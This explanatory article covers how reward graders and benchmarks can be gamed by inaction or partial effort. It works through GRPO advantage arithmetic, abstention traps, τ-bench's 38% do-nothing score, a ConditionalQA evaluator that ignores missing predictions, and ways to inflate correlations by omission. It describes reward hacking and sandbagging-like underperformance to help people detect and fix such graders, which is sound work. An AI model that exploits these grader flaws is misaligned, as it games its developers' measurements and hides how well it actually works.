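# Detecting whether a reward grader can be gamed by inaction or partial effort

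## How a grader's score becomes a reason to do less

Developers use graders to measure and train AI systems. A grader is whatever turns a system's output into a score: a suite of tests that runs the system's code, a comparison of a database with its expected state, a numerical metric, a learned model, or a language-model judge (a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output). Some graders give credit to outputs that took little or no work. For example, an empty file might pass the tests, or half an answer might get most of the points. A system trained on such a grader can learn to produce these outputs, because training reinforces whatever scores well. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the grader's score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

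### Graders in evaluation and in training

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at the task, and the outcome as the state of the environment when the trial ends. The outcome matters most for agents, models that act over many steps through software tools. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a grader that reads only the message will miss this.

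The guide sorts graders into code, models and humans. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to reject valid answers that come in an unexpected form. Models can grade free-form answers, but they cost more and need calibration against human graders. A task can have several graders, and the designer decides whether an output must pass all of them or only reach a high enough weighted total. A rubric works the second way, with a list of weighted criteria that are judged separately and combined into one score. Rubrics usually allow partial credit, a score between zero and full marks for part of the work. A process reward model is a learned grader that scores each step of a solution as well as the final answer.

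In an evaluation, people read a grader's score as a measure of what the system can do. In training, the score determines which outputs become more likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model generates a response, a verifier (called a grader here) checks the answer or runs tests, and an algorithm updates the model according to the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) states that when the reward is either 0 or 1, this training maximises the probability that the verifier accepts the response, averaged over prompts. That objective does not include correctness, so accepted responses count equally whether they are right or wrong.

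### Outputs with too little work in them

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. A null response contains no work, such as an empty string, an empty file, or an agent that stops without acting. A constant response is the same output for every task, such as a function that always returns 0. A truncated output starts properly but breaks off, perhaps before the function returns anything. A partial output is finished but covers only some of the task, such as a function that is correct only for lists of odd length. The floor score is the score the grader gives to a null or constant response.

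A related term is "degenerate solution", which means an output that satisfies the grader in a trivial way. An example is deleting the function under test, if the test suite then reports no failures.

In the cases discussed here, the grader runs as its designer built it and gives a good score to a poor output. An agent that rewrites the test files or edits the record of its own score has tampered with the grader, which is a separate subject. Moya and colleagues make the same distinction in their formal model, where the verifier and the set of wrong responses it accepts stay fixed, and only the frequency of those responses changes.

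### How GRPO turns scores into training

Many of the experiments on this subject use one training method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced it. For each prompt the method goes through these steps:

1. Sample a group of responses from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
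2. Score each response with the grader.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation. The quotient is the response's advantage.
5. Update the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

A separate term in the objective penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The rest of the objective depends on how each response's score compares with the others in its group, so a score of 0 can count as a success if the other responses scored lower.

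### When silence scores better than trying

The condition for learned inaction follows from the subtraction in step 3. Take one prompt, and let s be the score of a null response and a the average score of the model's real attempts at that prompt. If a share q of the group consists of null responses, the group's mean is qs + (1 − q)a. The distance of the null response from that mean is

s − [qs + (1 − q)a] = (1 − q)(s − a).

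As long as the group contains both kinds of response, this is positive exactly when s is larger than a. So training pushes the model towards inaction on a prompt when the null response scores more than the model's average attempt, whatever the absolute size of s.

A scoring rule that penalizes errors can easily give a model a reason not to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −0.5 and no answer 0. A model that is right 10% of the time earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.35 per attempt, so it scores higher by not answering. At accuracy p, the average is p − 0.5(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 1/3, so any model less accurate than that has the same incentive.

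In a group of twelve responses from this model, with ten attempts and two silences, the mean score is −0.29 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantages are as follows.

| Response | Number in group | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1.29 | 3.00 |
| Silence | 2 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Wrong answer | 9 | −0.5 | −0.21 | −0.48 |

Training reinforces the one right answer most strongly, so learning to answer correctly competes with learning to stay silent. The condition above determines only whether training makes silence more or less likely at the current accuracy. Where the run ends also depends on how quickly the model can improve, which can differ a great deal between models that look alike. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints of the OLMo language model that both began at 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic. With the same reward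 for correct answers, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

Penalties of this kind are often deliberate. Researchers who want fewer confident falsehoods reward a model for saying "I don't know", which is the intended behaviour when the model cannot answer a question. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, derive the same condition for the common version of the rule, which gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The break-even accuracy for this version is one half.

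Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, recorded what that rule can do under GRPO. They trained two small open models on factual questions from NaturalQuestions. Abstention rose early in training while accuracy fell, a failure they call the "abstention trap". Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 38.7% of the questions correctly and abstained on 6.0%. Afterwards it answered 34.9% correctly and abstained on 53.6%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 23.0% correct to 11.9%, and its abstentions rose from 32.5% to 83.0%. The break-even point would suggest a shift in this direction. On the questions they attempted before training, the two models were roughly 41% and 34% accurate, both below one half, and the weaker one abstained more often. Two models are a small sample, though, and the condition strictly applies prompt by prompt.

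The composition of the groups explains the speed. Among the groups that mixed abstentions with other responses, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common, and in such a group abstention always lies above the mean. Once a model abstains on everything, all scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and learning stops. When Gao and colleagues scored wrong answers and abstentions alike at 0, the advantage of silence disappeared: Llama's abstentions dropped to zero and its correct answers rose to 56.3%. (Its wrong answers stayed at 43.7%, which is the reason for penalising errors in the first place.)

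A model that learns to abstain on prompts where abstaining earns more reward can also start abstaining on prompts where answering would earn more. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, set so that answering everything lost points on average. Their training method subtracts a group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability that the model would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. Losing points on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones, because whether it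 answers depends partly on parameters that all prompts share.

The training curve gives little warning, because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model recovered, but only after about 6,000 steps of answering almost nothing. Both models chose between answering and refusing at a fixed first word, and no one has yet tested whether free-form refusals behave the same way.

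### Why evaluation and training need different tests

A grader that adds 0.2 to every score, whether the output is good, bad or empty, is misleading as an evaluation. A model that solves 10% of the tasks scores 0.30, and a program that does nothing scores 0.20. The same fault is harmless in GRPO training, because the group's mean also rises by 0.2, so subtracting the mean removes the bonus, and the standard deviation does not change. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives a short proof, which also covers multiplying rewards by a positive number. *SetGRPO* (2026) reports that such changes left the training coefficients unchanged in a check on frozen groups of responses.

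Suppose a grader gives 0.01 to an empty file, 0 to a failed attempt and 1 to a correct solution. An evaluator would hardly notice the flaw, because a model that submits only empty files scores one percent and a model that never submits them is scored correctly. In training, however, the division in step 4 enlarges small gaps. If eleven responses to a hard prompt fail and the twelfth is an empty file, the empty file's advantage is the square root of 11, about 3.32. A score of 0.5 or 1 would have given the same advantage, so the empty file is reinforced as strongly as a lone correct solution would have been. *ViRA* (2026) proves the mirror-image result for a single response that scores below the rest of its group by any amount.

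Something similar happens with small bonuses for agents. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes groups in which every attempt fails the task, so the task score cancels and a minor extra reward can supply nearly all of the training signal. The effect is limited because implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, and gaps well below that constant stay small. Some researchers also propose leaving out the division. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this removes a bias but gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers. Without the division, training would still push the model toward an empty file worth 0.01, but very weakly.

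The division can also move the break-even point. Che and colleagues worked out that once answers are so rare that a group holds at most one, every penalty for a mistake acts as a penalty of 1. The scaling preserves only the sign of the lone answer's advantage, so the advantage is the same size whether the penalty is 0.5 or 5. Under the rule in the worked example, this raises the break-even accuracy from one third to one half, so a model that has nearly stopped answering needs to be more accurate than before to start again.

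An evaluator should compare the floor score with zero and report it if it is higher. Someone training on the grader needs to compare the null response's score with the scores of the model's own attempts on each prompt. They also need to know the model's propensity, which is how often it produces null responses at the start of training, because a group without any null responses cannot reinforce them. The model's exposure to the fault is this propensity multiplied by the grader's false-positive rate, the share of wrong or empty outputs that it accepts.

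### The null-response control and the reference control

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, a monitor cannot detect the fault from the training logs alone. They compare two worlds with the same verifier, one in which every accepted response is correct and one in which some are wrong. The prompts, responses, rewards and updates follow the same distribution in both, so a monitor that sees only this record cannot tell the worlds apart. It needs some outside information about correctness, which Moya and colleagues propose getting from audits, in which someone establishes whether an accepted response is correct.

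The null-response control is one of the easiest audits to run. The tester submits an empty output for every task and records the grader's scores. Nobody has to inspect the responses, because an empty output is always wrong when a task calls for work. (Some tasks don't. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, partly because the correct end state is sometimes an unchanged database.) If an empty output scores above zero on a task that does call for work, the grader is giving credit for doing nothing. A score of zero doesn't rule out an incentive to do nothing. Under the rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, the control scores 0 on every question, yet a model with accuracy below one third still scores higher on average by not answering.

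The reference control tests for the opposite error by giving the grader a known correct solution, which should get full marks. Anthropic's guide recommends writing such a solution for each task to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders work as intended. In its example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for it at a particular path, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own. According to the guide, when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

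A grader that wrongly rejects good work can also encourage inaction, because it lowers the average score of an attempt. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly and the grader rejects half of those correct answers. The model's apparent accuracy falls to 25%, and under the worked rule its average score per attempt falls from 0.25 to −0.125. The model now scores better by staying silent, even though it should be answering.

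Both controls test the ends of the scale. A grader can give 0 to the empty file and 1 to the reference solution and still give 0.7 to the median function that only handles lists of odd length, as a rubric with generous partial credit might. The partial function can then score better on average than a full attempt, just as doing nothing can. If the model's full attempts succeed 60% of the time and score 0 otherwise, they average 0.6, so a partial function that reliably scores 0.7 is above the group's mean.

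## An agent that does nothing passes 38% of airline tasks

τ-bench is a test of customer-service agents. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, launched it in June 2024. In each task a language model plays a customer who wants, say, to cancel a flight or return a purchase. The agent talks to the customer, uses tools that read and change a simulated company's database, and has to follow a written policy. There are 50 airline tasks and a larger set of retail tasks.

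### How an unchanged database earns full marks

The grader checks the database after the conversation ends. For each task, the designers wrote down the correct tool calls, known as the gold actions. Running these on a fresh copy of the database produces the expected end state, and the agent passes this check if its final database is identical. Some tasks also list text, such as a number, that must appear in the agent's replies. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), which documents the scoring of the successor benchmark τ²-bench, describes the score as the product of these two checks, so an agent that fails either one gets 0.

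Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, check the ticket type and decline. Declining doesn't change the database, so the expected end state is the same as the starting state, and the task has no required text. An agent that ends the conversation immediately therefore passes, as does one that checks the booking and explains the policy.

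In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (July 2025) counted 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks as impossible requests of this kind. They built an agent that immediately returns an empty response, and it scored exactly those percentages. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. They also tried an agent that replies with the entire contents of the database. It passes the impossible requests plus a few tasks whose required text comes straight from a record, so it scores 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail.

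Whether a GPT-4o agent beats one that does nothing depends on the number of trials. τ-bench reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k trials, averaged over tasks. An agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so it gets 38% for any k. On the leaderboard in the *τ-bench* repository, a GPT-4o agent scores 42% for one trial but 20% for four. The best airline agent on the list, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drops from 46% for one trial to 33% for two. Every airline score on that leaderboard for two or more trials is below 38%.

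*SABER* (2025) suggests why inaction does so well. It divides agents' actions on τ-bench into those that change the database and those that only gather information, then uses a regression to find which deviations from the correct actions predict failure. Each additional deviation in the actions that change the database reduced the odds of success by 55 to 92% on airline tasks and by 87 to 96% on retail tasks, across three models. An agent that never changes the database cannot make an unwarranted change, so it fails only where the task requires a change or specific text.

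WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, has a similar fault in a different kind of grader. The answer key for some of its tasks is "N/A", and a language-model judge decides whether the agent's reply agrees with the key. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted an empty reply. This grader does check what the agent wrote, but it treated a missing answer as a statement that no answer exists. It also passed a reply that gave a journey as a 45-minute walk and an 8-minute drive, when the correct total was 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2%, partly because of this judge and partly because an agent could pass by listing many possible answers.

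A do-nothing agent costs almost nothing to run, but few developers had published a result for one. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and credited only GAIA, a test of general assistants, with reporting a trivial baseline, which was a search engine. τ-bench includes reference solutions, but its grader derives the expected database from the gold actions in those solutions, so replaying them passes whether they are right or wrong. A useful reference control here needs a solution that someone has worked out from the policy, independently of the gold actions. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, a cleaned version of the airline set keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks, partly because some answer keys cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling.

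### What the later versions changed

τ-bench has had two successors, τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026, according to the release dates on the website of Victor Barres. The rule that produced the airline floor is still there. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* compares a release from October 2025 with the one from March 2026, and both score airline tasks with the database check and the required-text check. An impossible request without required text therefore still gives full marks for silence.

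The tasks themselves did change. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement describes corrections to wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions, many of them from an audit by Amazon. The documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, reports more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks. Such fixes can raise or lower the do-nothing agent's pass rate. For example, if an answer key includes a flight cancellation by mistake, the agent fails that task, but if the corrected key leaves the database unchanged, the agent passes. The 38% figure is for the original airline tasks, so anyone using a newer release should run the do-nothing agent again.

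For retail tasks, the 2026 release added a language-model judge that checks written assertions, which could in principle require a proper refusal. But only 40 of the 114 retail tasks have assertions, so the database alone still determines the score for the other 74.

The telecom tasks, which were new in τ²-bench, are harder to pass by doing nothing. They begin with something broken, such as a phone whose mobile data is off, and the grader checks the state of the service at the end. According to Sierra, every completed task leaves a measurable trace in the environment. In 20 of the 114 telecom tasks, the grader also checks the agent's actions. *Tau3 Bench*, a third-party guide to the tasks, describes a case in which the required action is a transfer to a human agent, so an agent that cannot help still has to make a tool call to pass.

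### Correcting a score for the floor

One way to make the airline scores easier to read is to rescale them so that the do-nothing agent gets zero. If s is an agent's score and f the floor score, the corrected score is

(s − f)/(1 − f).

A perfect score remains 1. The GPT-4o agent's 35% becomes (0.35 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about −5%, and the 42% on the repository's leaderboard becomes about 6%. On the retail tasks, where the floor is 6%, GPT-4o's reported 61% drops only to 59%.

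The correction hides where an agent's points came from. Let d be the agent's pass rate on the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes, and a its pass rate on all the others. The first group makes up a share f of the benchmark, so s = fd + (1 − f)a. Substituting this into the formula gives

(s − f)/(1 − f) = a − (1 − d) × f/(1 − f).

The corrected score is therefore the pass rate on tasks that require action, minus a penalty for failing tasks that require none. The penalty's multiplier is 0.61 when f is 0.38 and 0.06 when f is 0.06, so the same rate of unwarranted refunds lowers an agent's score about ten times as much on the airline set as on the retail set. This difference comes from the mix of tasks, not from a judgment that airline refunds are ten times as harmful.

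Agents with very different behaviour can also end up with the same number, as these hypothetical airline agents do.

| Agent | Pass rate where nothing should change (d) | Pass rate on other tasks (a) | Overall score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 100% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Declines almost everything | 92% | 0% | 35% | −5% |
| Mixed | 50% | 26% | 35% | −5% |
| Never declines | 0% | 56% | 35% | −5% |

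The last agent completes more than half of the legitimate requests and mishandles every impossible one, while the second is almost useless but does little damage. That difference would matter to an airline. The correction also doesn't change the ranking of agents, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number. For the same reason, it cannot fix a training reward under GRPO, which cancels such shifts and rescalings.

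### When declining is the right answer

For most tasks, the null-response control requires that an empty output score zero. When the agent should refuse a request, a grader that checks only the final database cannot meet this standard without also scoring a correct refusal zero, because refusing and doing nothing leave the database in the same state.

When a request is impossible, an empty response scores higher than the average attempt as soon as some attempts make a forbidden change, so training reinforces the empty response. The agent should leave the database alone in that case, but it has no incentive to look up the booking first, and a habit of stopping early can spread to requests it should have granted. To distinguish an agent that checked the booking and then refused from one that did nothing, a grader needs evidence besides the end state.

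*Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026) gets this evidence by asking for a decision and a reason. Its 321 tasks are based on Indian payments, tax, form filling, travel and customer support, and many of the requests have no valid answer (17 of the 55 trip-planning tasks are infeasible). In the customer-support tasks, the agent submits its decision with a reason code, and the grader compares both with an independent oracle, a program that works out the right result from the records. A refusal with the wrong reason fails. An agent that has not read the order would have to guess the reason, which is harder when the reasons are more varied. If half of the correct refusals have the same reason, an agent that always refuses with that reason will pass half of those tasks.

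Structured answers also create a new way to reject good work. The instructions for the payment tasks did not say that the answer's fields had to be at the top level, and some models put them one level down, where the grader did not check. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 26 of the 50 tasks under the official rule and 32 when Bathla accepted one level of nesting. A correct final answer also does not prove that the agent did everything it should have along the way. Bathla concedes that the rules can miss a required step that leaves no trace, and cites an Indian banking benchmark in which 6.5 to 12.0% of each model's sessions passed a check of the final records alone even though the assistant had skipped a required step or made an unrequested change.

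Another remedy is to pair each impossible task with a nearly identical solvable one. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs, each differing in a single detail of the request, the environment or the available tools. One task asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version the agent should decline, the draft's year is 2024 in the file's metadata but 2025 in the official registry. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it goes ahead with the solvable version and declines the other. An agent that always refuses is right on half of the tasks but gets no credit for any pair. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability q gets credit for q(1 − q) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

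Liu and colleagues require an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, so stopping silently does not count as declining. On tasks that would change the environment, the agent must pass both a check of its tool calls and a language-model judge's reading of its final message. This catches an agent that cancels a customer's flight, finds that it can't book the replacement and only then declines to continue. The 132 pairs that ask only for information have no such change to check, so the result depends on the judge alone.

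Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models tested, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half. Small differences between models deserve little weight, because each model ran each task only once and the judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested. The overall scores are still informative, because a model that always acts or always refuses cannot score near 60%.

Pairing an impossible task with a solvable version helps less in training. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it never compares the two versions with each other. It reinforces declining on the impossible version, but it reinforces acting on the solvable version only if at least one attempt succeeds. If every attempt fails, refusals and failed attempts both score 0, so the solvable version does nothing to offset the tendency to decline that the model learns from the impossible one. It is therefore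 not enough for the second version to be solvable in principle, because the model has to solve it at least some of the time during training.

The easiest remedy is to report the two groups of tasks separately, as Liu and colleagues also do. For τ-bench, this would mean publishing d and a, the two pass rates in the table above, and would require no new tasks. The do-nothing agent would score 100% on d and 0% on a, so readers would not mistake it for a competent agent. Liu and colleagues also report the share of correct refusals among pairs whose solvable version the agent got right, which leaves out refusals by agents that failed to act when they should have. Even with separate reporting, d would be based on only 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), so a single task would move it by more than five percentage points, and an agent could still pass all 19 without saying anything to the user.

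The decision-and-reason rule seems the best of these options for training, because it can distinguish an informed refusal from an empty one on a single prompt. Pairs are more convincing in an evaluation. Separate reporting is worth doing in any case, since it takes no extra work and neither of the others replaces it.

### When a grader pays nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) raise the opposite concern in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, arguing that common graders discourage models too much from declining to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so models trained or selected on such scores learn to guess.

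*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) provides some evidence consistent with this. It tested search agents on questions that the available documents could not answer, and compared an ordinary search tool with one that refused and explained why. With the refusals, three of the agents raised their average abstention rate from 24.4% to 83.7%. Search-R1, an agent whose training reward gave no credit for answering "unknown", abstained in under 1% of cases and gave wrong answers in 94%. The reward may not be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also mostly ignored the refusals, and their abstention rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%.

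The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and to subtract t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of one third gives a penalty of 0.5, as in the worked example of the previous section. A threshold of one half gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. The charge in the floor correction, f/(1 − f), has the same form, but there the mix of tasks sets the price of an error, and here the designer does.

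With this penalty, a model does best by abstaining on everything if its chance of being right is below t on every question. Two models with the same average accuracy can therefore have different best strategies. Suppose t is one half and each model would get 20% of questions right if it answered them all. The first has a 20% chance on every question, so it loses 0.6 points on average per attempt and should never answer. The second is always right on a fifth of the questions and always wrong on the rest. If it can tell which are which, it does best by answering only that fifth, which averages 0.2 points per question. If it can't, it does best by abstaining on everything, even though it knows a fifth of the answers.

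This is defensible in an evaluation, since users cannot rely on a model that can't tell its knowledge from its guesses. It is more of a problem in training, because a model that has stopped answering produces no correct answers to reinforce. Gao and colleagues recorded this abstention trap at a threshold of one half. A trainer could start with a threshold below the model's accuracy and raise it as the model improves. This would remove the initial incentive to abstain on everything, though the model could still be less accurate on hard prompts than on average.

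GRPO can also change the threshold the designer intended because, as Che and colleagues worked out, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1 once answers are rare. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer should lose 9 points, and a model that is 60% sure should abstain. But in groups with a single answer, training on average reinforces an answer that is right 60% of the time. A high threshold can therefore lead a model to abstain on almost every question early in training and then, once answers are rare, reward it for answering with less confidence than the instructions require.

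## Metrics that score only what was submitted

Under the scoring rules described so far, a model that declines to answer gets a fixed score, usually 0. Some graders instead leave unanswered questions out of the average. Suppose a model has averaged A on m answered questions and its expected score on the next is x. Answering it changes the expected average to (mA + x)/(m + 1), which is higher than A only if x is higher than A, so the model gains by skipping any question on which its expected score is below its average. In effect, the grader gives each skipped question the model's average score on the questions it answered, so a model that averages 0.9 gets 0.9 for each question it skips.

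### One missing prediction in ConditionalQA

ConditionalQA is a benchmark in which a model answers questions about policy documents and states any conditions attached to its answers. The official evaluator compares a file of the model's predictions, listed by question ID, with the reference answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) tested this evaluator with constructed files for the 285 development questions. A file that copied every reference answer scored 1. Deleting one entry left the score at 1, but replacing that entry's answer with a wrong one lowered the score to 284/285.

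The evaluator goes through the reference questions one at a time:

1. It sets the question's score to zero if the file has no prediction for it.
2. If there is a prediction, it computes the score and adds it to a list.
3. After the last question, it averages the list.

The zero from step 1 never reaches the list because the instruction that adds scores to it runs only when a prediction exists. Xiao and Cai fix this by moving the instruction so it runs for every question, and the file with one deletion then scores 284/285. They note that an evaluator could also reject incomplete files.

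The two standard controls would have missed this flaw. The reference file gets full marks, as it should. An empty file makes the evaluator divide by zero and crash, which a tester could easily blame on the file. A reference file with one entry removed does expose the flaw, because a correct grader would give it a lower score. This test takes a minute to run and suits any grader that averages over a list.

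The repaired evaluator has to distinguish a missing entry from an empty list. Fourteen of the 285 questions cannot be answered from the document, and the correct response to them is an explicit empty list. An empty list can earn full marks on these questions, while a missing entry always earns zero. If the evaluator filled in missing entries with empty lists, a model that submitted nothing would get credit for those 14 questions, about 4.9% of the total.

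Xiao and Cai also rescored the saved answers of three models. The scores below are averages of the benchmark's exact-match metric, which can give partial credit on a question.

| Model | Predictions submitted | Official evaluator | Missing counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 285 | 58.63% | 58.63% |
| GPT6 Luna | 261 | 52.34% | 47.93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 232 | 58.02% | 47.23% |

These models' missing entries came from replies that failed the JSON format Xiao and Cai had asked for, not from skipping hard questions. Even so, Gemma appeared to match Haiku when it was more than 11 points behind on the full set. The fault does no harm when the prediction file is complete. Eight complete files from an earlier study scored the same under both evaluators.

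The distortion can be much larger. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including CTI-Bench. One CTI-Bench task is on the root causes of software vulnerabilities, and its grader excludes from the score any reply it cannot parse. It could parse only two of Gemma's 1,000 replies, both correct, so it reported 100.0%, whereas counting the unparsed replies as wrong gives 0.2%.

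A grader that counts correct items can pass incomplete work if it accepts duplicates. In a task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, the agent must leave correct password records for five users. The file check requires exactly five rows that match stored records. Xiao and Cai found that five copies of one valid row pass, although four users are missing. The grader needs to check that each requested item is there.

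### The brevity penalty

Machine-translation researchers had met the same problem by 2002, when Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU. BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's words and short word sequences that also occur in a human reference translation. Omissions don't lower precision. If a system outputs only the first four words of a 20-word reference, its precision is perfect because every word and sequence matches.

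BLEU therefore multiplies precision by a brevity penalty. If the output length c is below the reference length r, the penalty is

exp(1 − r/c),

and otherwise it is 1. The four-word output gets exp(1 − 20/4) = exp(−4), or about 0.018. An output of 16 words gets exp(−0.25), or about 0.78, so the penalty is mild for slightly short translations and severe for fragments.

BLEU sums lengths over the whole test set before it computes the brevity penalty, which multiplies the score. If a system leaves out one of 285 equally long sentences, the penalty is exp(1 − 285/284), or about 0.9965. This is almost exactly 284/285, the score that the repaired ConditionalQA evaluator gives for one omission. BLEU is stricter for larger gaps, since a system that leaves out half the text keeps 37% of its score rather than 50%. The multiplier never exceeds the share of the length that the system delivered, because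 exp(1 − 1/x) is at most x for any x between 0 and 1.

Papineni and colleagues used length instead of recall (the share of the reference that the output covers) because BLEU can compare an output with several reference translations. A system could then raise its recall by including every synonym that any of them used. But length is a crude substitute for content, since a system can leave out a hard clause and add words elsewhere to make up the length. BLEU can then penalize the padding only through precision.

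### Precision and recall for facts

Metrics for the factual accuracy of long answers reintroduced the problem. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a generated biography into short claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. It excludes prompts the model declines to answer. As with skipped questions, adding a claim raises the expected score only if that claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already there. A model that maximises this metric would therefore give only the sentence most likely to be true.

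In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Meta reported that using an automatic factuality score directly as the reward led models to write irrelevant or less detailed answers, so they added rewards for detail and relevance.

Two common remedies change the metric itself. One is a penalty for short answers, such as the brevity penalty formula that FActScore's released code applies to answers with fewer than ten claims. The other is a recall term. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), where recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. Their score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall. The table compares the two remedies on three hypothetical answers, with K set to 64.

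| Answer | Precision | Precision with length penalty | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, supported | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| 10 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 50 claims, 40 supported | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The length penalty stops the one-sentence answer, but ten safe claims still beat a much fuller answer. F1@64 ranks the fuller answer first. If S of an answer's T claims are supported, and S is below K, the score is 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim raises the expected score when its chance of being true is more than half the current score. For the answer with 50 claims, that threshold is 35%, so adding a claim can raise the expected score even when the claim is more likely false than true. A recall term can therefore replace an incentive to say too little with an incentive to guess, and the designer has to consider both when choosing K. A large K also rewards padding on a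 topic with few facts worth stating.

Recent graders for agents use precision and recall in the same way. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) gives agents simulated medical databases and up to 30 turns to find the proteins that cause a heart disease. Up to 30 of the 100 points are awarded in proportion to recall times precision. In a world with four causal proteins, an agent that correctly names only the one it is sure of gets 30 × 0.25 × 1 = 7.5 of these points. An agent that names all four and four wrong ones gets 30 × 1 × 0.5 = 15.

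### Missing files and missing patients

When a DrugTargetWorld episode reaches its turn limit, the grader scores whatever submission files exist. In 19 of the 20 worlds, an agent that names no proteins earns nothing for identifying them. The twentieth has no causal proteins, so the correct list is empty, recall is zero divided by zero, and the grader needs a special rule. If that rule treats a missing file as an empty list, an agent that ran out of turns gets the same credit as one that studied the data and found nothing. The grader could distinguish the two by requiring an explicit empty list for credit, as in ConditionalQA.

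When the benchmark scores whether a drug should inhibit or activate each protein, a causal protein that the agent never mentions counts as zero and stays in the average. But if the agent says it cannot tell two particular proteins apart, and the data alone don't separate them, the grader leaves the causal one out of the average. The agent has to name the pair, so it can't get this exclusion by omitting proteins from its answer.

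Another part of the score, worth up to 10 points, is easier to exploit. The agent submits an estimate of disease severity for each patient, and the grader correlates these estimates with the hidden true values, ignoring patients for whom the agent gave no estimate. Margolis and colleagues have a sensible reason for this, since only a fifth of the patients have heart scans and an agent may base its estimates on the scans alone. However, the formula doesn't account for how many patients are left out, and leaving out the middle of a distribution raises a correlation. Suppose an agent's estimates correlate at 0.60 with true severity across all patients, and both are normally distributed. If the agent submits only the lowest and highest tenths of its estimates, the correlation rises to about 0.80. In a world where the benchmark's own baseline reaches 0.50, the agent's score would rise from 2.9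 points to 8.7 even though its estimates are no better. Scoring every agent on a fixed set of patients, with a neutral value for each missing estimate, would remove most of the gain.

### When being cut off beats finishing

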